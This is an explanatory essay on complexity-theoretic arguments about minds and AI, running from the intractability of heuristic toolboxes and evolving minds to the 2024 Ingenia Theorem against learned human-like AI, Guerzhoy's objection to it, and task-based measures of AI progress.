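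A related suggestion is to settle for an approximation. Take The Best is a heuristic that compares two options cue by cue and decides on the first cue that distinguishes them. Sweers cites a proof by Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon that finding even a nearly optimal order for the cues is intractable. The toolbox theorems leave one kind of approximation open, because they concern finding a toolbox that scores as well as one guaranteed to exist. They don't settle how hard it is to find a toolbox that is right half the time when another is right every time.

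Rich and colleagues also argue that luck would not explain how evolution found good heuristics, though they grant that it is possible. If a coin lands tails 100 times in a row, we look for something that made tails likely rather than attributing the run to luck. Humans would also have needed to be lucky repeatedly, since their environment kept changing. Allowing a process to make random choices doesn't help either, because computer scientists generally believe that randomness cannot make an NP-hard problem tractable.

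Supporters can point out that heuristics evidently work. People and dogs catch flying objects without calculating trajectories, for example by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. Rich and colleagues reply that such examples cover only a small share of what minds do. They add that researchers can pick a task that suits a heuristic without showing that evolution or learning would tend to find the same match.

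The most serious objection is that this is a worst-case result, and our world may not be one of the bad cases. The philosopher Richard Samuels has complained that almost every interesting problem about the mind is intractable in the worst case. Rich and colleagues agree that the difficulty may come from unfortunate combinations of features. They think this makes the analysis useful, because supporters of the toolbox then have to say which features of the world rule those combinations out.

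That is a reasonable request, but it weakens the analogy with the coin. We know that 100 tails in a row are extremely unlikely with a fair coin, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely evolution was to find a good toolbox in our ancestors' environment. Simulations provide some evidence. *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* (2015), by Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues, reported that simulated evolution produced toolboxes good enough for survival but not ecologically rational ones. Sweers notes that they used a very simple environment, and that learning might still produce ecologically rational toolboxes even if evolution could not.

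Rich and colleagues call the toolbox theory "crucially incomplete", but say explicitly that they have not shown it to be incorrect. Its rivals also have intractability problems, so it has lost an advantage over them without becoming worse than they are. Naturalists therefore shouldn't dismiss Bayesian accounts of reasoning just because heuristics look easier to use.

### Leaving the design to evolution

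In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich and colleagues extended the argument to two other theories. One is resource rationality, which Lieder and Griffiths describe in *Resource-rational analysis* (2019) as the optimal use of limited computational resources. Finding the best balance between the quality of a decision and the resources it uses can be even harder than making the decision itself, so Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution has already found good ways of making most decisions.

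The other theory, massive modularity, comes from evolutionary psychology. It holds that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each of which uses only a small part of the available information. A module for detecting cheaters, for instance, would be active in many social situations but would use little of what the person knows.

All three theories make thinking cheap by having evolution design the mind. Rich and colleagues express this design task as a single problem. Let $p(s)$ be how an agent perceives situation $s$, and let $C(p(s))$ be what a mind with design $C$ then does. A function $m$ grades the result from 0 to 1. Evolution has to find a permitted design whose average grade is high enough,

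$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)), s\big) \geq v_{min},$$

and whose cost stays below some limit. The theories differ in which designs they permit. A toolbox as a whole may use only a few features of a situation. Each module is limited in the same way, but all of them together may use every feature. Resource rationality is the only one of the three for which the cost varies between designs.

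The design problem is NP-hard for all three kinds of mind. This time the reduction starts from a problem called Exact Cover by 3-Sets. For example, a teacher has a list of trios of pupils who work well together, and wants to divide the class into trios from the list, with every pupil in exactly one. A fast method for designing any of the three kinds of mind could also be used to solve every case of the teacher's problem quickly.

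By contrast, classical rationality, which requires maximising expected utility, is intractable to carry out but easy to design. A short program can go through every combination of actions and possible situations and choose the best action. The same program works in any environment, so evolution would need to supply it only once.

This comparison favors the classical agent. Its short program works only if it can already tell how good each action would be, and the model assumes that it can. A toolbox, by contrast, has to contain the equivalent knowledge in its choice of cues and actions. The model also ignores how long the classical program takes to run, although an animal that is still deliberating when a predator arrives is less likely to survive and reproduce. Rich and colleagues do acknowledge that classical rationality could have been impossible to evolve for other reasons.

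They guess that evolution only partly explains how minds get good heuristics, and that it left minds able to put together their own strategies. They also suspect that the world is in some way "friendly", tending to present problems that can be solved. They admit that this isn't yet an explanation.

Defenders of heuristics have looked for such friendly features by experiment and simulation. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, describe experiments on the tendency of large rewards to be unlikely. Each participant priced gambles from one of three sets. Large rewards were unlikely in the first set and likely in the second, and in the third the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Nobody told participants to look for a pattern or gave them feedback. Later they chose between a certain payment and a larger one whose probability they didn't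 know. When the uncertain payment was high, participants who had seen the set with likely large rewards chose it about three times in five, compared with one in five for those who had seen the set with unlikely ones.

This shows that people can learn a useful regularity without being taught. But the regularity involved just two quantities, so it does little to explain how people could acquire a whole toolbox of heuristics.

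Hertwig and colleagues also describe a more relevant computer tournament, which compared ten strategies in 969 kinds of competitive and cooperative environments. One simple heuristic, choosing the action with the highest average payoff as if the opponent were playing at random, did well across a wide range of environments. Overall, it did better than the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution from game theory. If a few heuristics work well almost everywhere, a mind doesn't need to match them to situations very precisely, and a decent toolbox may be much easier to find. Hertwig and colleagues doubt that heuristics must fit their environments like a key in a lock. Still, the researchers chose the ten strategies in advance, so the tournament doesn't show that evolution or learning would have found the successful heuristic.

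### Inferring a mind from its behaviour

If minds are hard to evolve, scientists may have similar trouble working out their design. In *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), Rich, de Haan and colleagues treat the work of cognitive scientists as a computational problem. The input is a set of observations of a system's behaviour, and the output is a cognitive process that could plausibly produce that behaviour.

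*How hard is cognitive science?* considers this inference problem at different levels of explanation. Cognitive scientists usually distinguish what a mind computes, the steps it uses, and how the brain carries out those steps. The paper's abstract reports that the problem is intractable, or even uncomputable, at every level studied. A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve every case of it, however long it runs.

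The model deliberately favours the scientists. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) points out that the result holds even with complete data, no observation errors, and no doubt about which effects are real. More or better experiments of the same kind would therefore not remove the difficulty.

The earlier theorem on toolboxes helps to show why. Suppose a psychologist has recorded which of two actions a person takes in every situation, and wants to find a toolbox of limited size that chooses the same actions. If we call the recorded action the satisfactory one and require a perfect score, this is toolbox adaptation with two actions, which is NP-hard. Without the limit on size, the psychologist could list every situation with its recorded action, but the list wouldn't explain how the person decides, even though it would match the data perfectly.

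This is again a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular mind is beyond understanding. Scientists may also have evidence besides behaviour, such as brain anatomy or how a skill develops in children. Such evidence helps with the computation only if it narrows the possible theories in a way that makes the search easier. Rich and her colleagues later adapted this kind of argument to engineers trying to build a human-like mind from recorded behaviour.

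## 2021 to 2026: from limits on minds to limits on building AI

The 2021 paper describes an imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who tries to explain a mind from records of its behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a mind from the same kind of records. They argue that this task is also intractable, and that real engineers can't expect to do better.

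The paper circulated as a preprint in 2023 and was published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in September 2024. Its theorem is the joint work of six people, with van Rooij as first and corresponding author. Rich is listed last, but the last four names are in alphabetical order, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed.

The six authors are responding to AI companies that expect machine learning, at its present pace, to lead inevitably to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By general intelligence they mean the kind of range of abilities an ordinary person has. For example, the same person can play chess, work out why their opponent has left the room in anger, and later use the episode in a novel.

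### An engineer with every advantage

The paper grants that thinking is a form of computation, so some program produces human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia can repeatedly draw examples of what people do, each pairing a situation $s$ with a behaviour $b$. The examples contain no errors, unlike the text real engineers collect from the internet. Dr. Ingenia may also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

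The formal version of the task is called AI-by-Learning. A situation is a string of at most $n$ bits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might display in situation $s$. The examples come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than a limit $K$, such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

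The fraction on the right is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The program only has to beat this by a small margin $\epsilon(n)$, and the learning method only has to find such a program with a small probability $\delta(n)$. Both must be non-negligible, meaning that each shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts describe each stranger the traveller has to trust or refuse. If one of the two responses is human-like in each situation, random guessing succeeds half the time. With $\epsilon(n) = 1/n$, the program has to be right in 51% of situations. With $\delta(n) = 1/n$, the learning method may fail 99 times out of 100.

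The authors prove that no polynomial-time method can do even this in general. They call the result the Ingenia Theorem.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Its input is a length limit $k$ and a supply of examples, each a string of $n$ bits labeled 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of length at most $k$ predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which is true.

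The two cases are hard to tell apart, even though they are very different. Labels can follow a strict rule and still look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, and there are far too many programs to try them all.

Now suppose that someone had a fast method $\mathbb{M}$ for AI-by-Learning. With the figures from the traveller example, they could solve Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human-like behaviour. Set $K = k$ and run $\mathbb{M}$ on the examples.
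2. Do this 1,000 times with fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a 1% chance of finding a program that is right 51% of the time, so the chance that every run fails is at most about 1 in 23,000.
3. Test each of the 1,000 programs on a million new examples. One that is right 51% of the time will almost certainly score above 50.5%, and one that does no better than a coin toss will almost certainly score below it.
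4. If any program scores above 50.5%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

In the second case $\mathbb{M}$ can't produce a program that passes the test, because no program within the length limit does better than chance. A longer program might, so Dr. Ingenia's program has to obey the same limit. The procedure takes polynomial time if $\mathbb{M}$ does. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. That is impossible if, as computer scientists generally believe, no fast randomised method solves NP-hard problems.

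### Decoys and theoretical tools

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad ability such as language or perception. They consider existing systems at best "decoys" that look human-like in casual tests but differ from people in a vast number of situations. They argue that building a mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to build the parts and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

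The authors expect rigorous tests to expose the decoys, and cite studies in which apparent likeness to humans disappeared under closer testing. They add that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. This makes the prediction hard to refute, because if a system passed every test so far, they could say the tests had been too easy.

The second half of the paper is about what AI is for. In 1983 Herbert Simon gave the field two goals: to make computers do smart things, and to use computers to simulate people to learn how people work. The authors want to revive the second goal without "makeism", their term for the belief that building a mind is the way to explain one. They find this belief in some of Simon's early work. In 1957 he announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that their range would equal that of the human mind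 "in a visible future".

The authors want concepts and proofs from computer science. They give the example of sorting a list. Several different procedures sort equally well, and each could run on a brain, a computer or a system of water pipes, so a sorted list doesn't reveal which procedure produced it. Van Rooij's long-standing test of tractability helps narrow the options.

This part of the argument barely depends on the Ingenia Theorem. Even if engineers built a program that behaved exactly like a person, the sorting example gives reason to doubt that it would produce that behavior in the same way.

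### What the paper takes from Rich's earlier work

The paper cites two of Rich's earlier publications. It cites the 2020 paper on evolution once, as an example of how formal models can test claims about what could have evolved. It cites the 2021 paper three times, for the difficulty of assembling a model of the mind from parts, the limits on what we can learn about theories from data, and the view that cognitive science can't go any faster. The proof depends on Hirahara's theorem, not on either of these papers. The paper doesn't cite the 2019 toolbox paper, Rich's work on the axioms, or anything by Gigerenzer.

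The new paper still draws on the 2021 one, which had already used an imaginary researcher, error-free pairs of situations and behaviours, and a limit $K$ on the length of the answer. Rich, van Rooij and Ronald de Haan worked on both.

Dr. Ingenia's problem resembles the toolbox problem just as closely, although the paper doesn't mention this. A toolbox scores a point when $T(s) \in D(s)$, and Dr. Ingenia's program scores a point when $A(s) \in B_s$. In all three problems, the task is to find a short procedure that gives acceptable responses.

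| Search | Input | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution or learning seeks a toolbox (2019) | A full description of the environment, with limits on the number and length of heuristics | A toolbox that acts satisfactorily in a minimum share of situations | NP-hard for any fixed minimum above zero |
| A scientist seeks a theory (2021) | A list of observed behaviours, with a limit on the theory's length | A theory consistent with every observation | Intractable with the length limit, uncomputable without it |
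| An engineer seeks a human-like program (2024) | Examples drawn from a distribution, with a limit on the program's length | A program that does slightly better than chance | Intractable |

Unlike the other problems, the engineer's requires a program that works in situations it may never have encountered, whereas the scientist only has to account for the observations on the list. The engineer's minimum score is also better chosen than the toolbox's, because Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat random guessing, while a toolbox with two actions can often reach a low minimum by always taking the same one.

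All three results concern the worst case, but they led to very different conclusions. In 2019 Rich and her colleagues said only that the toolbox theory was incomplete, while the 2024 paper concludes that building a human-like AI is infeasible in practice.

### The objection that the proof isn't about people

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, thinks the theorem doesn't support this conclusion. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), he objects that $\mathcal{D}$ stands for two different things in the paper he criticises. When that paper introduces the problem, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution that a fast process could generate, and the appendix requires the learning method to succeed "regardless of the distribution".

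The reduction needs the second meaning because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people, so a method that learned only human behaviour would be useless for solving it. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast process could generate. As Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

He illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human-like AI" with "recognising ImageNet pictures" throughout the paper, every step of the proof still holds. It then seems to follow that no machine can feasibly learn to label the pictures, but machines learned to do so in 2012. A similar substitution would seem to show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

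Human behaviour has structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what they see has the regularities of natural scenes. Guerzhoy compares the paper's inference to calling one particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability is hard in general. Some satisfiability problems have a special form that makes them easy, so it is necessary to check whether the particular problem is one of these.

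The paper's definition requires a program to produce human-like behaviour more often than chance would. If each situation is a typed question and the possible behaviours are all strings of letters up to a certain length, almost every string is gibberish, so the chance of hitting on a human-like answer at random is close to zero. A program that always answers "I don't know" gives an answer that a person might well give to most questions. It beats chance easily, however long the questions become, and nobody would call it intelligent. Yet the authors say that existing AI systems necessarily fall short of even this standard, which can't be right for human answers to typed questions.

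One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is hard to learn. For example, no learner could predict the messages someone produces by encrypting text with a secret random key. Guerzhoy replies that this task is hard only because the data doesn't include the key. It is also a poor test of human-likeness, since another person couldn't predict the messages either. When people follow a known algorithm, the data may well include their intermediate steps or even a computer program for it, which makes learning easier.

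Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, lists the objection as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the original paper appeared. The six authors do not seem to have published a reply. The nearest thing to one is a social media post by van Rooij that Guerzhoy cites. Guerzhoy takes both the post and the original paper to imply that limiting the proof to distributions a fast process could generate is important. This limit excludes some patterns that no mind could produce, but it still allows endless streams of gibberish, so it doesn't bring the theorem much closer to human behaviour.

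The objection is correct in its main point, that the theorem doesn't show human behaviour is hard to learn. This doesn't mean that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

### Learning methods that suit their environment

Machines learned to label ImageNet with convolutional neural networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, because an ear looks much the same in the top left corner as in the bottom right, but it would be little use if the pixels were scrambled. A built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others is called an inductive bias. Every learning method has one, and no method is best for all problems.

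Guerzhoy's point about learning methods closely resembles Gigerenzer's about heuristics. The recognition heuristic works where fame correlates with success, and a convolutional network works where pictures have the right kind of structure. Neither has to work in every conceivable environment. To show that AI-by-Learning is infeasible for human behaviour, one would have to show that no learning method both has a suitable bias and runs fast enough.

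Rich's earlier work suggests the reply that somebody first has to find the method with the suitable bias. The Ingenia Theorem applies to any method Dr. Ingenia may use, including trying out many learning methods and keeping the best one, so this method must also fail on some distributions.

But they needn't include the one that matters. Researchers found a bias that suits photographs within a few decades. Whether they can find one that suits all of human behaviour is an open question, and Guerzhoy grants that they may never do so. The theorem doesn't show that this search will fail, but it gives people who call AGI inevitable a reason to explain why they expect it to succeed.

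### The fact that minds evolved

A physical process produced human minds, and the 2024 paper allows for this by limiting its claim to systems built "in the short-run". Engineers have months or years to build an AI system, while evolution had billions of years.

If the number of steps really grows exponentially, extra time helps as little as faster hardware does. Four billion years is 400 million times as long as ten years, which would let a method that takes $2^n$ steps handle about 29 more yes-or-no facts. Having $10^{30}$ organisms search in parallel would add another hundred or so. So if exponential growth made a search hopeless for engineers, it would soon have made it hopeless for evolution too.

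Guerzhoy argues in his 2026 paper that if producing creatures with human language is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such a coincidence.

His own objection from 2024 suggests a less drastic way out, which is that the problem may be hard in general but easy in the case that evolution faced. Rich and her colleagues leaned the same way in 2019 and 2020, when they rejected luck as an explanation for good heuristics and suspected that the world is "friendly". If evolution faced an easy case for this reason, engineers may face one too.

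In defense of the 2024 paper, Rich could answer that evolution didn't have to imitate anyone. Any creature that survived was good enough, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to match a mind that already exists. This is a fair point, so the evolution of minds doesn't prove that a machine can learn to be human-like from examples. Children do learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, but they start with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

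### Success at tasks and likeness to people

The 2024 paper says that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", but on some tasks it has scaled up a great deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this time was about an hour for the best model and had been doubling about every seven months.

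METR's result counts against the paper's forecast if "performance" means success at long software tasks. It doesn't show that the models are human-like, since a program can finish a task in a way that no person would. Van Rooij and Guest, in a later article without Rich, insist that "tasks are not capacities" and still hold that AI systems cannot scale. Failures at particular tasks wouldn't confirm the theorem, because a model may fail from inadequate training even if better training is feasible.

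METR also had to choose which tasks to test, and a result about one set of tasks can't settle a claim about all of them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this precise. Let $\Pi(\tau_j, A)$ be how well a system $A$ does on task $\tau_j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $G_\mu(A)$ be its average score when tasks turn up with probabilities $\mu$. Then

$$\inf_{\mu} G_\mu(A) = \min_j \Pi(\tau_j, A).$$

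If we can choose the mix of tasks freely, we can lower a system's average score to its score on its worst task. A system that scores 0.9 on programming and 0.2 on organising a house move averages 0.83 if nine in ten tasks are programming, but 0.27 if nine in ten are house moves. Anyone who claims or denies that a system is generally competent therefore has to say which tasks they mean and how often each comes up.
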